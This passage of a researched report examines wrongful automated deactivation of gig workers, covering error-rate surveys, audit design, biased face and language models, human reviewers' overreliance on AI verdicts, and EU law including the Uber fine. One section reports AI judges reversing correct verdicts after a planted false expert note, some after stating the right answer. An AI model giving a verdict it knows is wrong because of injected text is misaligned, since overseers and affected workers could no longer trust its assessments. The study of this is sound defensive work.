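The Chicago count has the best coverage. Walk-Morris reports that fewer than 4% of more than 30,000 removed drivers had returned. POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026), a reprint of the article, gives about 3.5% for 1 January 2019 to 20 July 2026. The low rate could mean that the companies seldom remove the wrong person, or that they seldom correct their mistakes. Uber reinstated most of the drivers in the additional cases that ABC7 sent it, which suggests that the companies leave at least some mistakes uncorrected. However, those drivers had sought out a television reporter and may have had unusually strong cases.

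In New York, two rival drivers' organisations give almost opposite figures for how often drivers who appeal get their accounts back. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance surveyed 341 deactivated drivers, and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights organisation, analysed the responses. Khafagy reports that 154 of the Uber drivers had appealed and 95% of those were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which runs an appeals process with Uber, responded that it had won back more than 4,000 accounts in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber told the news site Work-Bites that it couldn't confirm the 4,000 figure, according to *NYC App-Based Drivers*.

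Both percentages could be accurate. Drivers who get their accounts back within a week have little reason to fill in the alliance's survey about deactivation, and the guild's figure covers only drivers for whom it opened a case. Neither organisation drew a random sample of removed drivers, so neither figure describes New York's drivers as a whole.

Other surveys have similar recruitment problems. In Seattle, Drivers Union helped the researchers reach the drivers they interviewed. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* surveyed 727 drivers across the United States, all of whom had lost an account in the past five years, so it can't show how common removal is. Its online summary doesn't describe how the campaign group found them. For *Fired by an App* (2023), a drivers' organisation and a civil rights group surveyed 810 current and former drivers in California. Two thirds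 had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently, but that figure doesn't show how many of the deactivations were mistakes.

Human Rights Watch offers more direct evidence, because it asked deactivated workers in Texas whether the platform had eventually cleared them. Nearly half of the 40 workers said it had, which Human Rights Watch takes to indicate "a high error rate". Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points in each direction, and this sample wasn't random.

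The platforms' own figures also count removals. Even when a platform removes few workers, a large share of those removals can be mistakes. Uber has said that fewer than 2% of its New York City drivers were permanently deactivated in half a year. The imaginary platform with a million accounts flags only 1.9% of them, but if it removed everyone it flagged, more than half of the removed workers would be honest. Neither Uber nor Lyft gave Capital & Main recent figures when it reported on deactivations in *Striking Back*.

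Seattle now requires app companies to report on deactivations, reinstatements and workers' challenges. The first reports were due by 31 July 2025, with new ones due every quarter, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. New York City's consumer and worker protection department proposed reporting duties for ride-hailing companies in its draft rules, *Requirements for HVFHV Services and Protections for Drivers* (2026). Such reports can provide complete counts in place of surveys whose samples are disputed, but they can't show whether a worker who never challenged a removal was honest.

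### An audit that could answer the question

To find that out, someone has to investigate workers who did not complain, though not necessarily many of them. Suppose an auditor picks 80 of the 800 silent workers in the earlier example at random and finds that 10 were honest. The Wilson interval for that result is 7% to 21%. Adding the 160 successful appeals puts the wrongful share of all 1,000 removals between 22% and 33%, a range of about 11 percentage points, compared with 80 before the audit.

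A full audit would start with a random sample of all removals, whether or not the worker appealed. The auditor would also need a written definition of a mistaken removal. Otherwise one reviewer may clear a courier who briefly used a brother's phone, while another upholds the removal because the rules forbid using someone else's phone.

The sample should also include approved accounts. Auditors need them to estimate how much fraud the platform misses, and without that figure nobody can calculate the base rate or the false positive rate. Including them also helps reviewers stay impartial, because a reviewer who sees only removed accounts knows the platform's verdict on each one, even if the auditor has deleted it from the files.

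For the same reason, reviewers should not see the original verdict, the rationale, the result of any appeal, or whether the account is open. In Marek's case, they should not see the risk score either, at least until they have reached a conclusion. At least two people should judge each case separately, because frequent disagreement would mean that the audit's answers are unreliable. Meta's trained reviewers found only about half of the hijacked accounts that its specialists identified, so the choice of reviewers matters as much as their number.

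Most importantly, reviewers need new evidence. An audit that only rereads the old files measures whether reviewers agree about the same incomplete evidence. The Gambian couple's inspection form did have the wrong year on it, so ten careful readers of the file could all have confirmed the company's verdict. A phone call to the mechanic would have settled the case. For other accusations, the reviewer might ask a licensing authority whether it issued a document, or invite the worker to a video call.

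Some workers will have changed their phone number or will not want to speak to the platform again. The auditor should report these cases as unresolved and not count them as fraud. If 60 out of 457 cases remained unresolved, the share of workers wrongly removed could be up to 13 percentage points higher than the confirmed share.

The figure of 457 comes from a standard formula. Suppose the auditor expects about 5% of removals to be wrongful and wants an answer within 2 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence:

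sample size = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 457

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, the 0.05 and 0.95 are the expected shares of wrongful and correct removals, and the 0.02 is the margin of error. If each case took an hour, one person could review all 457 removals in about three months. A sample of that size is about as informative for a company that has removed 20,000 workers as for one that has removed 200,000.

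The expected 5% is only a planning assumption. If about half of the removals turned out to be wrongful, as in the example with a million accounts, 457 cases would give the share to within about 4.6 percentage points. That is less precise, but still enough to show that the platform had a problem.

Approvals need a different kind of sample. On the imaginary platform, only about one unflagged account in 1,000 is fraudulent, so a random sample of 457 would probably contain at most one fraudulent account. The auditor can include more accounts with risk scores just below the threshold, where missed fraud is more likely, then weight the results to match those accounts' real share of the workforce.

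A platform could also learn from flagged workers without reviewing anybody's file. It could let a small random share of workers with less serious flags continue to work, perhaps with a cap on payouts and more frequent selfie checks. If some kept making real deliveries, that would be evidence of their honesty that the platform normally can't collect after removing them. The platform would let some fraud through, and the approach would be irresponsible where passengers' safety is at stake, but it would suit a flag raised over a new phone.

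### Mistakes that fall unevenly

An average error rate can hide a group of workers who suffer most of the mistakes. Kersley's *The new kind of automation putting gig economy workers at risk* describes a 2021 investigation that documented 14 cases in which Uber Eats' face-checking software, which was not a language model, misidentified non-white couriers in Britain. Uber removed them or threatened to do so for supposedly letting someone else work under their names. One courier, whom the article calls Omar, said the selfie function in his app was broken and he had to take the picture on another phone. Uber said that people always oversaw the system and that workers could appeal.

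Fourteen cases show that the problem occurred, but give no rate. Measuring the rate requires running the software on many faces from each group. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka did this with 189 algorithms for the US standards agency NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). The groups differed most in false matches, where software takes two people for one. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others, with high rates among people from West and East Africa and East Asia. False non-matches, where software fails to recognise the same person in two pictures, varied much less, though in poorer-quality border photographs they were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

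Platforms can make both mistakes. A false non-match makes an honest courier look like a stranger using the account. A false match can do harm when a platform searches for duplicate accounts, because two workers with similar faces then look like one person with two identities. Face-matching software has improved considerably since 2019, so the old figures can't show how large the gaps are on any platform today, but they do show that an auditor has to measure the two kinds of mistake separately.

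Language models are another possible source of unequal treatment, since they read what workers write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave several models remarks in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgements about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical criminal trial where a remark by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others.

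The trial was artificial and the models are now old, so its results don't estimate what would happen to a courier's appeal. But a platform could easily run a similar test by writing Marek's message about his broken phone in several dialects, and in the English of someone still learning the language, then running each version 20 times with the rest of the file unchanged. If "Approve" became "Escalate" more often for one version, the model would be reacting to how the courier writes. Gabani found fairness audits in the research on content moderation, but lists appeals and procedural justice among the least developed areas of research on fraud and online safety.

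The Asian Law Caucus reports that 69% of drivers of colour and 57% of white drivers in the California survey had experienced deactivation. The figure was 86% for drivers who did not speak English and 61% for fluent speakers. These gaps are hard to interpret because biased customers, faulty software, longer hours on the road and the way the organisations found their respondents could all contribute.

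Equal removal rates can be misleading too. Schwartz and colleagues found that Seattle's platforms deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but that drivers of colour more often got their accounts back. They concluded that removals of drivers of colour more often involved problems that could be resolved. That is plausible, and comparing removal rates alone would have missed it. The difference in reinstatement might also reflect which drivers came to the union for help.

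An audit should therefore report at least two figures for each group, the share of honest workers who lose their accounts and the share of removed workers who are honest. Two groups can match on the first figure and differ on the second. Suppose the system from the first example wrongly flags 1% of honest workers in each of two groups and catches 90% of the fraud in both. If 2% of accounts in the first group and 0.5% in the second are fraudulent, about 35% of flagged workers in the first group are honest, compared with 69% in the second. An accusation is therefore much less believable in the second group, even though honest workers in both groups face the same risk of being falsely accused.

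Comparisons between groups also need more cases. If 5% of removals are wrongful in one group and 8% in another, an auditor needs about 1,060 removals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Platforms may not know their workers' race, but they often know which language a worker has chosen in the app. The reports that the Seattle Office of Labor Standards requires include workers' preferred languages and census tracts, which could at least help an auditor choose which groups to examine.

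## When does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer can correct a wrong verdict only if the case reaches them, and they may still agree with the verdict. In recent experiments, people often accepted a language model's mistakes, and written reasons sometimes made them more likely to do so. People did better when they saw the model's evidence without its conclusion, and probably when they knew something the model didn't. None of these experiments tested decisions about platform workers' accounts, and most used members of the public instead of trained reviewers.

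### Two thresholds

Suppose a model estimates the probability that each flagged account is fraudulent. The platform chooses two thresholds. It approves accounts below the lower one, rejects those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

The right thresholds depend on what each mistake costs. If a review costs $20 and a missed fraudster costs $500, a review isn't worth its price when the probability of fraud is below 4%, because approving the account then loses less than $20 on average. The same reasoning gives both thresholds:

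low threshold = cost of a review ÷ cost of a missed fraudster

high threshold = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of removing an honest worker)

Steve McDougall lost at least $400 a week, and Seattle drivers who sought help waited a median of 11 weeks for reactivation. A worker who lost $400 a week for 11 weeks would lose $4,400, which puts the high threshold at 99.5%. But if the platform counts only its own loss, say $100 to recruit a replacement, the high threshold drops to 80%. Workers with scores between 80% and 99.5% would then lose their accounts without human review, although the model and the evidence are the same.

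These formulas assume that reviewers are always right. The more mistakes reviewers make, the less a review is worth, and the fewer cases it makes sense to escalate.

The thresholds also depend on calibration. A platform that rejects accounts when the model puts the probability of fraud at 99.5% or higher expects to remove at most five honest workers for every 1,000 rejections. If only 90% of those accounts are fraudulent, it removes 100 honest workers. To check the model's calibration, the platform first needs people to judge a sample of cases. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines how to automate as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a limit. It derives a minimum amount of expert evaluation that any such method needs, so a platform can't set a safe threshold without some careful human work.

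Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) show in *Human-AI Complementarity* how a confidence threshold can work well. Their model at Google DeepMind judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. People decided instead when confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, so accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

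Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had much less success with a wider range of questions. People combined with GPT-5-mini were 69.3% accurate, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. The model was wrong and the people right in only 8.9% of cases, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those cases. On questions about deception and sabotage, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fraud also involves deception, so a platform should test whether its model's confidence can separate right decisions from wrong ones before relying on a confidence threshold.

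### When the queue is too long

Thresholds determine how many cases go to reviewers, who can only get through as many as staffing allows. Reviewing the 18,900 flagged accounts in the earlier example for 15 minutes each would take 4,725 hours. That is about a year's work for three reviewers if each spends 30 hours a week on cases.

With only two reviewers, more than 6,000 cases would still be waiting at the end of the year. The platform could hire a third reviewer, let suspended workers wait longer, or narrow the gap between the thresholds so that the model decides more cases alone. The least visible option is to cut each review from 15 minutes to 10, which would nearly clear the queue and still let the platform say that a person had reviewed every case.

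Public agencies have the same problem. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of American unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% when claims surged during the pandemic.

A suspended courier loses income while waiting for a review. A platform with a backlog could let workers with less serious flags keep working until a reviewer is free. It would then bear some of the cost of the delay and have a reason to hire enough reviewers.

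Review queues can also affect groups differently. Gabani cites research showing that escalating cases according to a model's uncertainty can be unfair. If a model is less certain about messages from people who are still learning English, for example, those workers will wait for a reviewer more often. They may also get a more careful decision, so an audit would need to measure both the delay and the outcome.

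### Low confidence and missing evidence

A platform can send a case to a human reviewer because the model is unsure or because the file lacks something the policy requires. These rules often select different cases. Suppose the model had returned "Reject" for Marek with a stated confidence of 97%, based on the new phone, the new city and the dark selfie. If the platform reviewed only cases below 95% confidence, his account would close without human review. A rule based on missing evidence would still send his case to a person, because nothing in the file meets the policy's definition of evidence of sharing.

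The second rule needs a policy that lists the evidence for each verdict and a reliable way to check whether that evidence is in the file, but it doesn't need a calibrated model. A program can more easily confirm that the face-matching software returned a clear mismatch than that a receipt is genuine, and a language model might treat an unreadable document as proof.

A reviewer who knows what evidence is missing also knows what to do next. "No clear selfie" suggests what would settle Marek's case, which "80% confident" does not. The platform could even ask him for the photograph before involving a reviewer, much as Amazon's system can request more information about a seller.

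But a complete file can still be hard to judge if the evidence conflicts, as when a courier's selfie matches but his account was active in two distant cities at once. A rule based on low confidence might catch that case. It makes sense to require human review whenever either rule applies.

Neither rule works if the model guesses when information is missing. Models differ widely in how often they guess instead of answering "I don't know". A platform that switches models should therefore expect the number of escalations to change and should retest its escalation rules.

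### What the reviewer changes

Of the 18,900 accounts flagged in the earlier example, 9,900 belong to honest workers. If a reviewer looks at every flag and reverses 60% of the wrong ones, 3,960 honest workers still lose their accounts. If the reviewer reverses only 5%, 9,405 lose them. Uber's statement that it deactivates no driver without a human review would be true in both cases.

A high reversal rate isn't enough, because the reviewer must also leave the correct flags alone:

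| Reviewer | Honest workers removed | Fraudsters removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9,900 | 9,000 | 48% |
| Reverses 5% of wrong flags only | 9,405 | 9,000 | 49% |
| Reverses 60% of wrong flags only | 3,960 | 9,000 | 69% |
| Reverses 60% of all flags at random | 3,960 | 3,600 | 48% |

The last reviewer spares as many honest workers as the third but is no better than chance at distinguishing them from fraudsters. To judge its reviewers, a platform therefore needs cases where it knows the right answer. It could mix some into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers.

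The reviewer who reverses 5% may be showing *overreliance*, which means accepting a machine's wrong verdict when the evidence should have led them to reject it. Rare disagreement doesn't prove overreliance, which can be seen only in what people do when the machine is wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI systems answering quiz questions together. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both of the AI responses on offer, but accepting an AI answer was usually sensible because people alone got only slightly more than a third of the questions right. The teams got 81.7% right, better than the best AI on each team.

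### With and without written reasons

Jain and colleagues tested this on sentences where their model had low confidence. They divided several hundred people into ten groups. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the model's work, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or stated confidence.

When the model's verdict was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw this information did significantly worse than those without help, who were right 61.5% of the time. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, despite prominent warnings that the information could be misleading.

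People who saw only the search results and quotations did better. They were right 79.3% of the time when the model was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. The second figure was not significantly different from the accuracy of people working without help, so the evidence helped people without misleading them. When several of them voted on each sentence and the model decided the cases where its confidence was high, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

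A fraud reviewer could work the same way. Marek's reviewer would see when and where each phone was used, the receipt and the dark selfie, but not the model's "Reject" or the paragraph justifying it. The model could still leave the receipt out of the evidence it selects, so the reviewer would also need the full file.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of written reasons depended on the task. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, either in words or as a map of the parts of the picture that mattered. The explanation still made them more confident.

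In a second experiment with similar puzzles, each group had 20 people, and the AI system was right on six puzzles out of ten. People who read a language model's rationale corrected 16% of its wrong answers, while those who saw another system's probabilities for each option corrected 38%. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that rationales did harm.

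Rationales clearly helped in the third experiment, which used questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. Again, each group had 20 people and the model was right on 60% of the questions:

| What people saw with the model's answer | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Rationale by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
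| Rationale by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of a rationale with the text and may notice where the logic fails. Even with the best rationales, though, people missed more than half of the model's mistakes. Reviewers can check some fraud cases the same way. Under a policy that does not count a new phone as evidence of sharing, a reviewer can see when a rationale misapplies the rule. But a reviewer can't tell from the reasoning alone whether a mechanic wrote the wrong year on an inspection form.

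Xu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they showed people a model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

Showing reviewers the arguments for both sides might reduce overreliance on the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed some participants a model's arguments for both possible answers before they discussed the question with it. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Jain and colleagues also tried opposing arguments and found neither overreliance nor any improvement, perhaps because people ignored the long text. A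 reviewer with a full queue would probably find a short list of evidence on each side more useful than two long arguments.

### What a useful review needs

The best-supported answer is that reviewers catch mistakes when they have evidence that the model lacked. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that people's own knowledge probably contributed to the success. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for longer were less likely to be right. A simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's could explain much of the result.

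That advantage shrinks as models learn more, but a better model still has no access to what a mechanic would say on the phone. Like Amazon's checkers, a platform's reviewers need sources outside the file, such as licensing offices, delivery records and the worker, because they may have little to add if they only reread what the model was given.

In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, though, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer who suspects Marek could search for reasons to doubt his receipt and find some. The reviewer would do better to decide beforehand what would clear him, such as a matching selfie in good light, and then ask for it.

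Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which forming a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict reduced overreliance. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, people who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer. But everyone in that experiment answered first, so it can't show whether answering first helped. The quiz players also began with their own guess, and even when they were highly confident, they kept it only 38.1% of the time.

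Recording a reviewer's first judgement also lets the platform see when they changed their mind after reading the model's verdict, and later check whether the change was an improvement. If reviewers mostly switch from right to wrong, the platform should stop showing them the verdict.

The evidence that reviewers need enough time is indirect. Magesh and colleagues ran a trial with eight officials who decide claims for unemployment benefits in Colorado. A quality team compared the questions these officials wrote without AI with those the agency had originally sent for the same claims. The team preferred the trial questions 56% of the time and the original ones 26%. The officials in the trial had no backlog to clear, which may explain the difference, but they may also have been more experienced, or have taken extra care because they knew researchers were watching.

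A reviewer needs the authority to overrule a verdict in order to correct it. None of these experiments tested how much authority matters, because the participants' answers always counted. Real reviewers may need a manager's approval to restore an account, or may have targets for cases per hour. If reviewers get into trouble for clearing a fraudster but never for rejecting an honest courier, rejection is the safer choice for them even when the evidence is weak. A platform can learn something about these pressures by comparing how long reviewers take to confirm a verdict with how long they take to reverse one.

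Experience helps reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, but it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These results show that specialist training can't replace the other safeguards, but they don't predict how often fraud reviewers would be misled, because the system was simulated, did not use a language model and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 images.

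*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the model's output was biased, the suggestions helped much less, and additional reasoning from the model did not restore the benefit.

Paying people for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered participants a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus made people without help more accurate on the sentences the model had got wrong, but those who saw the model's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much.

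The best form of help can change as reviewers improve. In a later round of the same research, people working without help had become more accurate, and showing reviewers the quotations no longer gave a significant advantage. Showing the evidence, verdict and confidence together now made reviewers less accurate overall. A platform that tests its review screen on new staff should therefore test it again once they have experience.

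### The case against mandatory human review

Human decisions about benefits are often wrong. Magesh and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 40% in a federal workers' compensation programme and report that 44% of food stamp denials were incorrect. They also describe "benefits roulette", in which the result may depend more on the official than on the facts.

The first figure comes from a 2008 report on improper payments, so some of the errors may have favoured claimants. The second comes from government data on "case and procedural" errors, so an incorrect denial may sometimes mean that an official broke a procedural rule, not that the person was entitled to food stamps. Both figures are good evidence that a decision isn't reliable just because a person signed it, but they don't show that a model would do better, because neither comes from comparing people with a model on the same cases.

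In some tests the models did better than people. Jain and colleagues' model was right 87.7% of the time on the full set, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time. Requiring people to decide every case would have made the results worse. At Meta, the choice was less clear, because trained reviewers missed many hijacked accounts and the language-model agent wrongly flagged many innocent ones.

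The consultancy PwC says in *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) that human decisions vary with experience, training and fatigue, and that reviewers create backlogs when volumes rise. It expects AI to apply policies more consistently and to reduce the cost of each extra case to almost nothing. PwC advises companies on using AI for this work and offers no measurements to support these claims. It also advises against full automation where decisions depend heavily on context and judgement. Many accusations of account sharing require decisions of this kind.

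Consistency can do harm as well. If one reviewer believes that a new phone proves account sharing, the next may disagree. If a model believes it, every courier with a new phone faces the same mistake. Magesh and colleagues recall that a system introduced in Michigan in 2013 to find fraudulent unemployment claims falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. (It predates today's language models.)

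Platforms can keep human reviewers and reduce the variation among them by combining their judgments. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, while a majority vote of about five people per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Having five people review every flag would be expensive, but platforms might be able to afford two or three independent opinions before permanently deactivating a worker.

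A model can also help reviewers without recommending a verdict. In the Colorado trial, it suggested topics and drafted questions for claimants and employers. The officials sent its draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the quality team preferred their edited versions to the model's drafts. Magesh and colleagues found no sign of overreliance. The tool saved almost no time, and average quality was no better than without it. But two officials did write better questions with it, and both said it often suggested topics they would have missed. In Marek's case, such a model might suggest that the reviewer ask for a brighter selfie and check when he bought the phone, but the reviewer would still have to decide what the answers meant.

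### Automatic approval, human rejection

One compromise lets a model approve accounts by itself but never reject them. This protects honest workers from unreviewed rejections and lets them return to work sooner if the model clears them.

Suppose a model examines the 18,900 flagged accounts with new evidence, such as fresh selfies, and approves 60% of the honest ones and 5% of the fraudulent ones. It immediately restores 5,940 honest accounts and 450 fraudulent ones. That leaves 12,510 cases for reviewers, so the same staff can spend almost 23 minutes on each instead of 15. Even if they reverse only 5% of the remaining wrong flags, 3,762 honest workers lose their accounts instead of 9,405.

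Those approval rates are invented, and real models might do much worse. If a model flagged fraud as readily as Meta's agent, it would approve few honest couriers. Amazon's results are more encouraging, since the checkers agreed with every reinstatement the system proposed in live appeals. Fraudsters would also try to learn how to get approved automatically, so the platform would need to keep checking a random sample of approved accounts.

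The main danger is that reviewers could easily start to assume guilt in the cases that remain. They would know that the model had declined to approve every one of them, and in this example 68% would be fraudulent, compared with 48% of the original flags. Planting a few cases of workers known to be honest would show whether this was happening.

### Asking a second model

A second model could review the first one's verdicts far more cheaply than a person could. If the two models made mistakes independently, the check described earlier would leave only 99 of the 9,900 honest workers flagged. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if the second model is given the first one's verdicts.

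*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judging the work of AI agents change their verdicts when told that an expert disagreed. Four models judged whether agents had completed tasks such as moving records to a new database, and they could inspect the results themselves, for instance by counting the records. The researchers then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, the models reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had gotten right without it, depending on the model and the type of task.

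In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes of verdict by two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words, and then followed the note. For these models, longer investigations were associated with more changes of verdict. On four of the five sets of tasks, the note more easily led judges to fail good work than to pass bad work. In a fraud review, that imbalance would work against a flagged courier.

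If the second model in the earlier example correctly cleared 9,801 honest workers, then at a 40% reversal rate, 3,920 of them would be rejected again. This is only an illustration, because the tasks were not fraud cases, the judges were not the newest models, and 40% was the worst result. The researchers also measured these errors only with false notes. On a real platform, an earlier verdict is often right, so some deference to it would help.

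Judges changed their assessments much more when a note asserted that the work contained an error than when it asked them to check for one. Confident wording and an expert source strengthened the effect, while a note from an earlier AI judge had a smaller but still substantial influence. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes but didn't eliminate them, and also made the judges ignore some notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

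A platform should therefore give the second model the evidence and the policy, but not the risk score, the first verdict or the reasons for it. "Decide whether one person could have made this journey" is a safer prompt than "An earlier review found account sharing". If the two models disagree, the case can go to a person. They may still agree on a wrong answer, since neither can tell from Marek's dark selfie who took it.

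## What does the law require before a worker is removed?

In the European Union, a person must normally make the decision to cut off a platform worker's income, and merely confirming the software's conclusion doesn't count as making the decision. In most of the United States, workers have only the rights that their contract and the platform's own policy give them. The leading European cases concern software older than today's language models, but the rules apply equally to language models because they depend on what a decision does to the worker and whether a person really made it.

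### The European ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied throughout the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A *solely automated decision* is one taken without meaningful human involvement. Workers don't have to claim this protection before it applies, because the EU Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Bristows' commentary *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

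Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, sets out three conditions for the ban. There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Deactivation easily meets the first and third, because it ends a worker's income from the platform and often the contract too. Most disputes about platform workers are therefore about whether the decision was solely automated.

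Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. A platform that claims it can't run a delivery service without removing fraudsters instantly would have to show that automation is necessary and not just cheaper, which would be hard if it already employs fraud reviewers.

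Under the text reproduced in EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, workers can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision even if the consent or contract exception applies. The text also restricts decisions based on especially sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A platform that automatically closes an account after a failed face check would therefore need the worker's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is a weak basis when a worker who refuses would lose the job.

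Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people about solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. A worker can ask for this information later under Article 15.

### The €825 million fine on Uber

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes how the complaint led to three fines. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, and €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated decisions.

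The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents from 2018 to 2022, while The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* gives 2020 to 2022. The Dutch regulator found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud, without human involvement. The systems had also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The regulator says Uber has since stopped both violations. Neither account mentions a language model.

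The regulator's decision means that a platform can break the law by suspending a worker temporarily, even if it sees the suspension as a precaution while it investigates suspected fraud. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at the platform's decisions first.

Uber disputes the decision. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports Uber's reply that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate suspected fraudsters without human review. The regulator's published findings don't contradict the claim about human review, since the automated permanent deactivations they describe concerned ratings, not fraud. Uber says it never automated those either. However, DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that Uber said it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated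 systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The wording may be the newspaper's, so it isn't strong evidence against Uber.

The company also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud, and the regulator has not published a total. European privacy fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. This one is about 1.85% of Uber's, according to PPC Land, a news site for the advertising industry.

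Uber has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final judgment. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were under challenge. When the fine became public, neither Uber nor the regulator had released the full decision, so outsiders could not check its reasoning on points such as the contract exception.

The fine does not compensate drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. A separate Dutch case, described in de Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, challenges Uber's automated pay and ride allocation.

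### When two reviewers are not enough

The fine concerned decisions in which the regulator found no human involvement. An earlier case, about four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud, dealt with how much human involvement is enough. Uber's software had used dozens of rules to flag the drivers. Two members of Uber's risk team then had to agree before Uber closed an account, and they were supposed to look at facts beyond the software's findings. Uber told the drivers that its decision was final.

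In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this procedure as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, a summary by another law firm, BDK Advokati, explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him or her before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

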